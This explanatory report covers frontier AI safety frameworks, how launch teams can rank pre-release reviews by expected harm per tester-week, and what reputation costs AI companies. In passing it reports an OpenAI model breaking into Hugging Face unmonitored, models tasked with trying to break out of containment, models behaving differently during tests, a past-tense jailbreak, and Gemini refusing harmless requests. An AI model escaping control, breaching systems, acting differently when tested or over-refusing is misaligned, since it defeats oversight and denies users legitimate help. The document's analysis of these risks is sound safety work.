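In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to revise its framework before any of its models reached Critical, but the Critical finding came before it had done so. On 18 August 2026 the company said it was still rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the framework dated from 2023, despite the 2025 revision.

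OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of its framework by the start of December. Its list of safety publications for 7 October to 9 November includes new rules for model behaviour and a supplement to Astra's system card, but no new framework.

Meanwhile, OpenAI has changed its requirements through blog posts. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems. If these systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing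 cost of the activity it covers.

Ranking activities by technical risk works only if the developer estimates that risk accurately. Under its old priorities, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier training runs, which it considered the most dangerous activities, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that nobody was monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because the company had underestimated what it could do.

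It is also hard to tell whether OpenAI followed its own rule to halt development of Critical models until it had defined suitable safeguards. In August, when it had said only that it could not rule out a Critical capability, it paused many Astra workloads but continued some that met stricter security requirements. It described the necessary safeguards in the same September post that confirmed the finding. OpenAI can argue that this satisfied the rule, but it announced the standard at the same time as it announced that it had met it.

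By November, OpenAI was running its frontier training without live internet access and had teams of its strongest models continually trying to break out so that staff could find weaknesses. These changes and the reviews before each new stage move some of the required work to earlier stages, where customers and journalists see little of it.

### Anthropic's dropped pause commitment

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. It removed that unconditional promise in Version 3, released in February 2026. Anthropic now says it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Without a significant lead, it could continue.

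Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds had been harder to apply than it expected, because models could pass quick tests of biological knowledge without clearly being dangerous, and more convincing studies took too long. Governments had also moved slowly and become more interested in economic competition. Some of the protections planned for later models, especially security against the most capable states, might be impossible for one company alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, told *TIME* that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors raced ahead.

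The safety argument for this is reasonable. If a careful company stops and a careless one doesn't, the careless one may end up with the most capable model and the most influence over how others behave. But the argument also supports Anthropic's commercial interests, and nearly every developer could use it. Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed a draft, warned in the same article that without clear thresholds, danger could increase gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

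The new policy separates the steps that Anthropic will take alone from those it recommends for the whole industry. It also relies more on long written arguments such as the Risk Reports. According to Axios, Anthropic based its August 2026 claim that it needed no pause on a 186-page report. A long argument can cover details that a simple threshold misses, but it also makes it harder for an outsider to say that the company has broken its rules.

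Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic was still slowing down, delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks for new advanced models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reported that Anthropic had said the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents. The delay was voluntary, so Anthropic could choose when to end it.

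### What if a rival is less careful?

Other frameworks also address competition. Under OpenAI's "marginal risk" clause, the company may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are stronger.

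Anthropic's 2025 policy contained a similar exception, under which the company would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind has written that some of its safeguards make sense only if the whole industry adopts them, and that whether it adopts them may depend on what others do.

The case for these clauses is that safeguards cost money, annoy legitimate users, and bring less benefit if an attacker can use another model. A written exception is also more honest than a strict promise that the company would quietly break under pressure. OpenAI's requirement to announce any change lets critics object and makes it embarrassing to use the clause on weak grounds.

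A second unprotected model can still add to the danger. It might be cheaper, more capable or easier to use than the first, or give attackers a way to continue when the first company bans them. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rival's safeguards stop 60% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 99%. OpenAI could drop to 65% and still be more careful than the rival. The judgement about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI makes that judgement itself and would benefit from weaker safeguards.

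Confirming what a rival has done is also hard. In an essay on 30 November 2026, described in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI said that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. If so, it would struggle to confirm a rival's actions as rigorously as its own rules require. OpenAI proposed shared standards that would require companies to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Such standards would reduce the need for competitor clauses, but InfoCom noted that OpenAI did not specify who would enforce them.

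When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges any set of safeguards, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. This provision is less noticeable than the formal clause but may matter more in ordinary launches. OpenAI does not require a separate public announcement for it, so a rival's carelessness could make a launch look more acceptable without the company invoking the clause.

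### How outsiders score the frameworks

Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria in their 2025 assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The criteria covered identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company could have scored 52% by adopting the best practices already found among the twelve frameworks.

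In SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, Anthropic received 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Nearly all the companies had failed to quantify the risk they would tolerate, define thresholds for pausing development, or search systematically for unknown risks.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on more than their safety frameworks, which are one of six areas in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts judged eight companies on 35 indicators across the six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D-.

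The low scores are partly due to immature science. Nuclear engineers can estimate the probability that a valve will fail, but nobody has comparable data on an AI model helping to start an epidemic. This doesn't fully explain the scores, because a company can define a condition for pausing without calculating an exact probability. The scores are also out of date. Anthropic scored 35% for a policy that still contained its pause commitment, and OpenAI scored 33% for a framework it has since decided to replace.

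### Does reputation enter the rules?

OpenAI's framework does not mention reputation as a reason to test something first, and none of its five criteria concerns bad press, lost customers or embarrassment. Anthropic and Google DeepMind base their capability thresholds on harm to the world. Under these written rules, a biological test that could reveal a catastrophic weakness comes before a check for embarrassing answers, no matter how likely those answers are.

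The companies' rules use reputation more openly as a way to make companies keep their promises. OpenAI's rules include a section on "building trust" with the public, governments and other developers, mainly through disclosure and outside testing. Anthropic now publishes nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress towards them, so the main penalty for missing one is public criticism. The threat of criticism could work well for a company that markets itself as careful, but it works less well if the company sets easy goals or grades itself generously.

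The frameworks also contain little about the many harms below their thresholds, which are often the ones that ordinary users notice and journalists report. A team has to test for these in the time left after the compulsory reviews, and the capability thresholds don't prevent it from testing first for the failures that would look worst.

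## How can a team rank the remaining reviews when time is short?

A team can rank the reviews that aren't compulsory by grading each risk on a grid, estimating its expected loss, or estimating how much loss a week of testing would prevent. The last method works best when time is short, but it is unreliable for rare disasters because nobody knows how likely they are. It is safer to require the model to pass the reviews for those disasters before launch, and rank only the others.

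Suppose a company has 24 tester-weeks before a launch, where a tester-week is one tester working for one week. Its five remaining reviews would take 33 tester-weeks in total. The figures in this example are invented, and losses are in millions of dollars.

| Review | Chance that a serious flaw exists (p) | Chance that the review finds it and staff fix it (d) | Loss to other people (H) | Loss to the company (R) | Cost in tester-weeks (c) |
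|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 0.02 | 0.5 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 10 |
| Agent exceeding its authority | 0.3 | 0.5 | 400 | 600 | 8 |
| Offensive output | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 | 500 | 4 |
| Harm to vulnerable users | 0.4 | 0.6 | 300 | 300 | 6 |
| Data leak | 0.4 | 0.5 | 100 | 150 | 5 |

H and R are the losses that would follow if the flaw reached the public. Safety frameworks usually require the biological review, but here it is ranked with the others to show what can happen without that requirement.

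### Likelihood and severity on a grid

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, usually in three to five steps. Staff put each risk in a cell and deal with the worst cells first. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) started with more than 100 techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and chose ten that could help with catastrophic risks from AI. They strongly recommend risk matrices, which are easy to use and let a company compare very different risks. For instance, a team can describe health risks by the number of people affected and reputational risks in words.

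Matrices are also popular because they seem to work without data. According to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), people recommend them specifically when there is little or no data. The colours and scores can then make guesses look like measurements.

In the best-known critique, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Cox found through mathematical analysis that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps fewer than 10%. A matrix can put very different risks in the same cell and rate a smaller risk above a larger one. When frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe, using a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

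The risks in a model launch often follow that pattern. Suppose a team rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two. Biological misuse might get 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity, a score of 5, and a data leak might get 3 for each, a score of 9. The team would test for the data leak first. But if biological misuse has a 2% chance of causing 50,000 units of harm to others, and the data leak has a 40% chance of causing 100, then the expected harm from biological misuse is 1,000 units, 25 times the 40 units expected from the data leak.

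The order can even depend on which end of the scale means worst. If 1 is worst, biological misuse still scores 5 and the data leak still scores 9, but biological misuse now comes first because its score is lower. SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers, summarised research that identified this "ranking reversal" as a flaw of risk matrices. Raters also distort the scores. According to NC State's *A simpler way to assess risks*, people who are unsure tend to choose 3, so many risks end up with nearly the same score.

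Koessler and Schuett suggest partial fixes for several of these problems. A company can give severity more weight than likelihood, or replace likelihood with vulnerability, meaning how weak the existing controls are. It should also describe all risks at the same level of detail, because a team that splits biological misuse into ten weaknesses will rate each one lower, and all ten may end up lower on the list.

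These repairs help sort risks into rough groups, and a matrix is a decent way to start a discussion among people who disagree. It is much less useful for choosing between an eight-week agent review and a four-week check for offensive output, because it leaves out how long each review takes. Cox similarly argues that a company can't allocate resources effectively from a matrix's categories alone.

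### Failure mode analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers divide a system into parts and list how each part could fail, why it might, and what would happen next. In a common version, they rate severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three ratings to get a "risk priority number". The detection rating is useful because a risk matrix doesn't account for how easily people could overlook a failure.

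Koessler and Schuett left this method out of their list of ten. It was built for hardware, and they think it may be too simple for catastrophic AI risks, which can come from several interacting events. For example, an agent might break into another company's systems because it had broad permissions, the test network had a gap and the monitoring covered only some runs. A team that examined each part separately could rate all three faults as minor.

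Multiplying the ratings also has one of the matrix's problems, because a catastrophic failure can get the same score as a minor one. Ratings of 10, 2 and 3 give 60, and so do ratings of 3, 5 and 4. Failure mode analysis is more helpful for a well-understood part of the safeguards, such as the steps between a misuse classifier's alert and the decision to ban an account.

For failures with several causes, Koessler and Schuett suggest starting with bow tie analysis. Staff draw the causes of an event on one side and its consequences on the other, then mark the controls that should interrupt each path. The method takes little time and can reveal a path with no control, but it doesn't rank anything and leaves out interactions between causes.

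### Expected loss

Expected loss is the probability of a failure multiplied by the loss it would cause. Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, prefers simple numerical models combined with managers' judgement to rankings based on words or grades. Using numbers avoids the mistake with the data leak. It also makes disagreements easier to find, because two colleagues who both call a risk "moderate" may have very different probabilities in mind.

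Expected loss still measures the size of a risk, not the benefit of reviewing it. In the example, the agent and the harm to vulnerable users both have an expected loss to others of 120, so a team that used expected loss alone would rank them equally. But the review for vulnerable users takes two weeks less and is more likely to lead to a fix.

Putting a price on harm is also hard. The 50,000 in the biological row stands for $50 billion, and most of that would be a value placed on human lives. *Value of GCR information* (Barrett, 2017), a paper on global catastrophic risks, bases its calculation on the cost-effectiveness of reducing risk, partly to avoid equating lives and dollars. A team can similarly estimate deaths or injuries prevented per tester-week, but it then has no common unit for comparing that harm with lost revenue.

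### Would the result change anything?

Even a review of an enormous risk prevents no harm at a launch if the company will release the same model, on the same date and with the same safeguards, whatever the testers find. Decision analysts use the term "value of information" for the benefit of learning something before making a decision.

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, prove that if a company has already deployed an agent and can't repair anything, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, evaluation does nothing to reduce its losses, however large the sample. The evaluation program is then a net loss equal to its cost. When the company can make only one repair and has two candidates, finding out which is worse is valuable because it determines what staff fix.

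Evaluation can also lose its value when a company has plenty of capacity. If repairs take no effort and staff would make all of them anyway, the results don't affect which repairs they make. Anthropic was in a similar position when it applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model needed them. After that decision, another month spent checking whether the model needed the protections would have been less useful than a month spent trying to break them.

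A test result can be useful even if it doesn't block a launch. *From More to Better* (2026), which is about evaluation in product development, gives the example of a test that helps developers fix a coding agent's weakness at one kind of debugging. Whether that weakness should stop the launch depends on how often users would encounter it and how serious the consequences would be. Rare but damaging failures may justify blocking a launch even if average quality has improved. A result could also lead the company to restrict access or monitor a feature more closely.

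### Value per tester-week

A team can combine these considerations in one formula:

**Value per tester-week = p × d × L / c**

Without the review, the expected loss is p × L. The review prevents a share d of that loss, so a review that takes c weeks prevents p × d × L / c per week of work. L can be H, R or H + R. If L is H, the biological review prevents 0.02 × 0.5 × 50,000 = 500 in expected harm, or 50 for each of its ten weeks.

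| Review | Value per week on H | Value per week on R | Value per week on H + R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| Agent exceeding its authority | 7.5 | 11.25 | 18.75 |
| Offensive output | 0.5 | 50 | 50.5 |
| Harm to vulnerable users | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Data leak | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The team now works down each column and takes every review that still fits into the 24 weeks.

| Ranking by | Reviews left out | Weeks used | Expected harm to others prevented | Expected company loss prevented |
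|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | Offensive output, data leak | 24 | 632 | 212 |
| R | Biological misuse | 23 | 154 | 392 |
| H + R | Agent, data leak | 20 | 574 | 322 |

Ranking by reputation alone prevents less than a quarter of the harm that ranking by H would, even though the team completes four of the five reviews. This can happen even if everyone at the company cares about the risk of biological weapons. A disaster would cost the company $5 billion, but most of the loss would fall on other people, so the biological weapons review seems to offer the company too little for ten weeks of work.

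Ranking by H + R has a less obvious problem. It comes fairly close to the best result for other people, but it puts the check for offensive output ahead of the agent review, even though that check prevents only $2 million of harm to anyone outside the company. The check ranks higher because it also prevents $200 million of expected loss to the company.

Following a ranked list does not always produce the best plan. Under H + R, neither remaining review fits into the last four weeks, but replacing the review for vulnerable users with the agent review would raise the combined total from 896 to 902. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) gives another reason to choose reviews as a set, which is that their benefits are often correlated. If the agent review would uncover the same faulty permissions as the data leak review, a team that has done one should lower its estimate of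 the other's benefit.

The inputs p and d are easy to misjudge. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that existing public benchmarks could support useful claims about frequent harms, and uses a test with 520 prompts as an example. If a random prompt has a 1% chance of triggering a flaw, the test will almost certainly find it. If the chance is 0.01%, the test has only about a 5% chance of finding it. A team that uses the same d for both flaws will be far too confident about the rare one.

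Models can also behave differently during tests, and attackers can try things that testers didn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that putting a harmful request into the past tense has bypassed safety training. When testers have covered only a narrow range of attacks, d should be low, even if they ran thousands of prompts.

The value of d also falls as the launch approaches, because it includes the chance of a fix before then. Blocking a particular insult may take an afternoon, while a weakness in the biological safeguards may require weeks of retraining. Reviews whose problems take longest to fix should therefore start early, even if a quicker review has a slightly higher score.

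Screening first can lower c. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with inexpensive tests and moving to demanding ones if the results are unclear or worrying. In its cybersecurity example, the first test points the model to the vulnerable code. A model that fails even with that help is unlikely to succeed in real conditions, but success is only a weak sign of danger. If a one-week screen ruled out the risk in half of all launches, and the rest still needed a ten-week review, screening and review together would take six weeks on average.

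This works better for dangerous capabilities than for safeguards. A model that clearly can't do an easy version of a task probably can't do the hard one, provided it is performing at its full ability. Safeguards that survive an easy attack may still fail against a harder one.

### When nobody knows the probability

If someone lowers the estimated chance of a biological flaw from 1 in 50 to 1 in 5,000, the review's value on H falls from 50 to 0.5 a week, the same as the check for offensive output. The team would then do the other four reviews instead.

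In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) point out that estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe depend on debatable assumptions and may only give a very broad plausible range, so they recommend thresholds with a margin of safety. When two estimates are a hundred times apart and both defensible, a manager who wants to launch can pick the lower one and get the ranking they want without saying anything false.

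A gate removes that choice by making the biological review compulsory. The team spends ten weeks on it and ranks the other reviews for the remaining 14 weeks. If the lower probability is correct, the team prevents $137 million of expected harm to others, slightly less than the $154 million it could have prevented by skipping the biological review. If the higher probability is correct, the gate raises the expected harm prevented from $154 million to $632 million. A team that gives the higher estimate even a 5% chance of being right should do the biological review.

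The gate also makes a poor ranking of the other four reviews much less harmful, though the ranking still matters. If the company ranks them by reputation alone, it now prevents $574 million of expected harm to others, compared with $154 million before.

Other industries can sometimes set numerical criteria for passing a safety review. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures preventing continued safe flight should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are easier to test but leave out much of what determines the risk, such as how many attackers there are and what else they need to cause harm.

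Making every review a gate would not solve the problem. If the gates need 40 tester-weeks and the team has 24, somebody will rank the gates, probably without writing the ranking down. The company then needs to add testers, restrict the release or move the date. Mougan and colleagues suggest that anyone weighing the burden of an evaluation should consider how far a company's constraints are self-inflicted, and a launch date the company chose is a good example.

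### Can the harm be undone, and would anyone notice?

The loss from a failure often grows until someone stops it, though most of the methods above treat it as a fixed amount that arrives at once. If a faulty agent causes $10 million of harm a week and the fix takes a week, the harm comes to $20 million when staff notice after one week and $310 million when they notice after thirty. A team can estimate L by multiplying the weekly harm by the number of weeks it would take to notice and fix the fault, then adding any damage that can't be reversed.

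*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends treating risks as more urgent when harm is frequent, when others can copy it quickly, and when there is little time to intervene. The right response may be safeguards before deployment, rapid response, long-term monitoring or routine management, and it can change as safeguards improve or a capability spreads. A short review before launch may therefore be enough for a problem that staff can detect and fix within hours, but not for a leak of medical records, because fixing the flaw doesn't undo the disclosure.

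Complaints are a poor way to find out whether harm has occurred. In Zhang and Esposito's model, only some users who experience a failure report it, and that share can change as the user population changes. This is especially worrying for vulnerable users, such as children or people in a mental health crisis, who may not recognise bad advice, let alone report it. The team should give a review higher priority if the failure it checks for would produce few complaints.

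Discovering a failure quickly reduces harm to others because staff can intervene, but it often increases reputational loss because journalists and customers see the failure too. Offensive output is an extreme case, since it is easy to spot and quick to correct. Ranking reviews by reputational risk (R) puts such failures first partly because they are visible, but that visibility also makes a long review less necessary for protecting other people.

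The form of release affects every row. A company can't recall published weights, and Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that it can't monitor their use either. The same flaw should therefore have a higher H in an open release, and the company should not count on finding it after release.

### When does reputation deserve a place in the score?

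There are legitimate reasons to care about R, because a loss to the company can eventually harm other people. A company that loses customers' trust may have less money for safety research, and one that loses its staff's trust may lose the people who do that research. Koessler and Schuett warn that companies expecting financial trouble may be tempted to reduce their safety efforts. A developer whose advice governments trust may also be able to improve the rules for everyone.

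That doesn't justify adding the whole of R to H. Suppose the agent flaw does $400 million of damage and the company pays the victims $100 million in compensation. The victims then lose $300 million and the company loses $100 million, so the total is still $400 million. If the team puts the full $400 million under H and the compensation under R, it counts $100 million twice.

When customers move to an equally safe competitor, the company also shouldn't describe all the lost revenue as harm to the world, because much of it goes to the competitor. Shareholders still have a legitimate interest in the loss, and the company may choose to spend testing time on preventing it.

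In the example, the ranking depends on how much of R represents harm to others. If the team counts more than about 18 cents of each dollar of R as harm, the offensive output review moves ahead of the agent review. Suppose the company would respond to a $500 million loss by cutting $20 million from safety work. If each dollar of that work prevents one dollar of harm, only 4 cents per dollar of R belong in H, and the agent review should stay ahead. If each dollar prevents five dollars of harm, the figure is 20 cents and the order changes.

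Nobody can measure the benefit of safety spending precisely enough to settle this, and the people estimating it have an obvious incentive to believe that their company's success is good for the world. They can check their reasoning by asking whether they would accept the same argument from a competitor. If they wouldn't count a rival's lost sales as harm to the public, they should explain why they count their own.

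A single combined score hides this disagreement. Separate columns show when the company puts protecting itself ahead of protecting other people, but they don't resolve conflicting objectives, which Ziosi and colleagues list as an unsolved problem in AI risk management. With a combined score, a manager can get the same result by raising R a little, and a reader would see only a change in rank.

### A procedure for the launch team

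A team could apply all this in one or two meetings, using rough estimates and spending most of the time on the reviews whose order is in doubt.

1. Write down which decision each review could change and what result would change it. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends settling this before building the evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, asks for the results that would trigger actions such as stopping a launch or adding monitoring. If nobody can name one, postpone the review.
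2. Choose the gates before anyone calculates a score. Include the reviews that the safety framework requires, and any others where the harm could be catastrophic and irreversible and nobody can estimate its probability well. If the gates don't fit, change the date, the staffing or the form of release.
3. Ask several people to estimate p, d and c for the remaining reviews without seeing each other's answers, then let them compare reasons and revise. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend a formal version of this, the Delphi technique. The same people should score every review where possible. In Zhang and Esposito's study of an AI job interviewer, two reviewers scoring the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, enough to hide a real improvement when the stricter one joined.
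4. Put H and R in separate columns and calculate a value per tester-week for each. Note beside them whether the company could reverse the harm and how soon it would notice. If these considerations already changed the estimate of H, don't count them again.
5. Rank the reviews by H and use R to decide between those that are close. Before accepting the list, check whether another combination would fit the available time better and whether two reviews would find the same flaws.
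6. Put a date on every result and repeat the important tests after major changes. In the job interviewer study, an evaluation lost much of its usefulness after about five weeks, though Zhang and Esposito caution that this estimate is imprecise. A model that is still changing before launch may need new results sooner.
7. Record every override, including who made it, which review moved, how much H and R changed, and why. Keep the scores of the reviews that the team left out.

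Companies don't always publish their scores for the risks they set aside. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one framework only 25% for its prioritisation of severe and probable risks, partly because those scores were missing. Outsiders could see which risks the company had chosen but couldn't check whether it had chosen well.

An override can be reasonable if the team has new evidence or a manager knows that another group has already tested for the same flaw. But suppose an executive replaces the agent review with the check for offensive output because a competitor has just had bad press. The record should then state that the change is expected to save the company $110 million and cause $58 million more harm to other people, and the executive should sign it.

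## What does reputation cost or earn an AI company?

Real values for the R column in the worked example above are hard to estimate. Alphabet's share price fell sharply after two embarrassing AI failures but recovered within weeks or months. Governments can do more lasting damage by blocking a product or refusing to buy it, and the US government has done this to Anthropic over its safety rules. A reputation for safety seems to help a company recruit, though much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own chief executive.

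### What Anthropic told investors

A US company must file a document called an S-1 before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic's came out on 26 October 2026, and 93 of its 335 pages covered risks to the business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Those pages describe most of the ways a company's reputation can affect its income.

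Reputation affects an AI company most directly through its customers. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts, even if it won in court. Anthropic risked these losses because its limits were too strict for one customer, so a strong safety position can lose sales as well as win them.

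Customers may also dislike the safeguards themselves. In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) compared two launches from the same week. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, while Anthropic advertised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions. Fewer false alarms are an improvement only if the safeguards still stop dangerous requests.

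Governments can also block a company's sales to other customers. In June the US Department of Commerce restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled them for all customers until the restrictions ended. Anthropic warned that such measures could damage its image among customers, partners, employees and investors (Reuters, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026).

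Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could cause a public backlash and sweeping regulation. This risk reduces the commercial return on Anthropic's own testing, since even a perfect safety review would not protect it from a careless competitor's mistakes. It also gives a cautious company a financial reason to want industry-wide rules.

Anthropic acknowledged in its S-1 filing that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it might fail to identify capabilities it should restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It added that other developers might not adopt similar safety measures, and that people could object to its positions on political and social questions, or to its silence on them.

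Lawyers write these warnings largely to limit liability. If a listed risk later materialises, the company can show that it warned investors, so it has good reason to list almost everything. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings, told CBS News that sprawling lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The law firm Jones Walker cautions that patterns in risk factors don't necessarily reflect a company's internal priorities.

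After a close reading, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had also tailored its tone to its audience, playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety so that it would sound like a normal business. But a company can be sued over misleading statements in a prospectus, which makes them riskier than similar statements in an essay. The S-1 is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic sees these channels as real, but poor evidence of how much each one matters.

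### Harms that cost the company little

A company's filings can also show which harms it expects to pay for. US rules require listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 AI incidents with filings the companies involved made before and after each one. In half of the cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing.

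Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as false answers and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. In one case from November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not disclose that type of risk in either of the filings compared.

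Fraud is a more surprising omission. Companies had not disclosed the risk in 42% of these incidents, many of which involved outsiders misusing a system, such as by running deepfake scam adverts on Facebook. The victims lose the money, and US law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post. In the ranking formula, H is high and R is low, so a team that ranked its reviews by R would put the fraud review near the bottom.

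Allmendinger and colleagues observed only what companies disclosed, so a company may have lost money in some of these incidents without saying so. The sample also leaves out private companies, which at the time included OpenAI and Anthropic. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, although harms to society remained almost entirely absent from disclosures.

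### Three share-price moves

The best-known estimates of reputational loss come from the stock market. Three cases appear in the table.

| Date | News | Share price that day | Other influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February 2023 | Factual error in an advert for Google's Bard chatbot | Alphabet down 7.7% | Microsoft had presented an AI search engine the day before |
| 26 February 2024 | Continuing criticism of images made by Google's Gemini | Alphabet down 4.4% | Wider doubts about Google's position in AI |
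| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic announces a training delay | Anthropic up 15.9% | Index funds had to buy the shares, and investors expected strong revenue |

In the advert, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside our solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. The error hurt nobody, but Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value that day. Investors were probably also reacting to competition from Microsoft, which had just shown a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Google's presentation in Paris on 8 February seemed thin by comparison, and the mistake supported an existing fear that Google was losing its lead in search. By mid-May the shares were above their price before the fall.

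The Gemini failure began with Google's attempt to avoid a different embarrassment. Image generators often produce stereotypes, such as showing only white men when a user asks for doctors, so Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people. But it didn't make enough exceptions for prompts where a range made no sense, and users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 got some pictures of Black and Asian soldiers. The model also became more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February 2024. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results "completely unacceptable" and promised better evaluations and red-teaming.

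A short test with historical prompts would probably have caught the problem. Alphabet's 4.4% fall, worth about $90 billion, is a weaker argument for such tests than its size suggests, because it came two trading days after Google had withdrawn the feature, and the shares had not fallen on the day of the withdrawal. The shares also recovered within about three weeks. On 18 March they rose 4.6% after reports that Apple might put Gemini on the iPhone, which took them above their price before the fall.

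By contrast, WPXI reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45 on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the six-week training delay. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that investors reward caution.

A lot else happened that day. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*, the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading, which obliges funds that copy those indexes to buy the shares. The investor article *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) also lists speculation about high November revenue and reports of a coming announcement on encryption, and notes that the shares had already risen on the two previous trading days. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) reports that shares in two security companies also rose, Palo Alto Networks by 10.1% and Cloudflare by 11.8%. Neither had delayed a model,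 so at least some of the day's news must have affected more than Anthropic.

Index buying doesn't guarantee a rise either. Reuters' *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) notes that SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100. The safest conclusion is that the delay did not worry investors enough to outweigh the good news.

Anthropic's total value also doesn't clearly show whether investors reward safety. In June, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggested that a premium valuation would show that the market preferred safety to speed, and that investors might otherwise consider the company "too safe". Anthropic listed at about $1.5 trillion, but its third-quarter revenue was roughly 12 times that of a year earlier, which could explain a high price without any premium for safety.

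### Event studies

Financial economists use event studies to separate a piece of news from the general movement of the market. They estimate how a share usually moves with the market and subtract the expected return from the actual one:

**Abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)**

Here β measures how strongly the share tends to follow the market, and α is its average return when the market is flat. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days. We can make a rough estimate by assuming that Alphabet's β was 1 and its α was 0. The S&P 500 index fell by about 1.1% on the day of the Bard news, so Alphabet's abnormal return was about −6.6%. During the Gemini fall, the index lost about 0.4%, and Alphabet's abnormal return was −4.0%.

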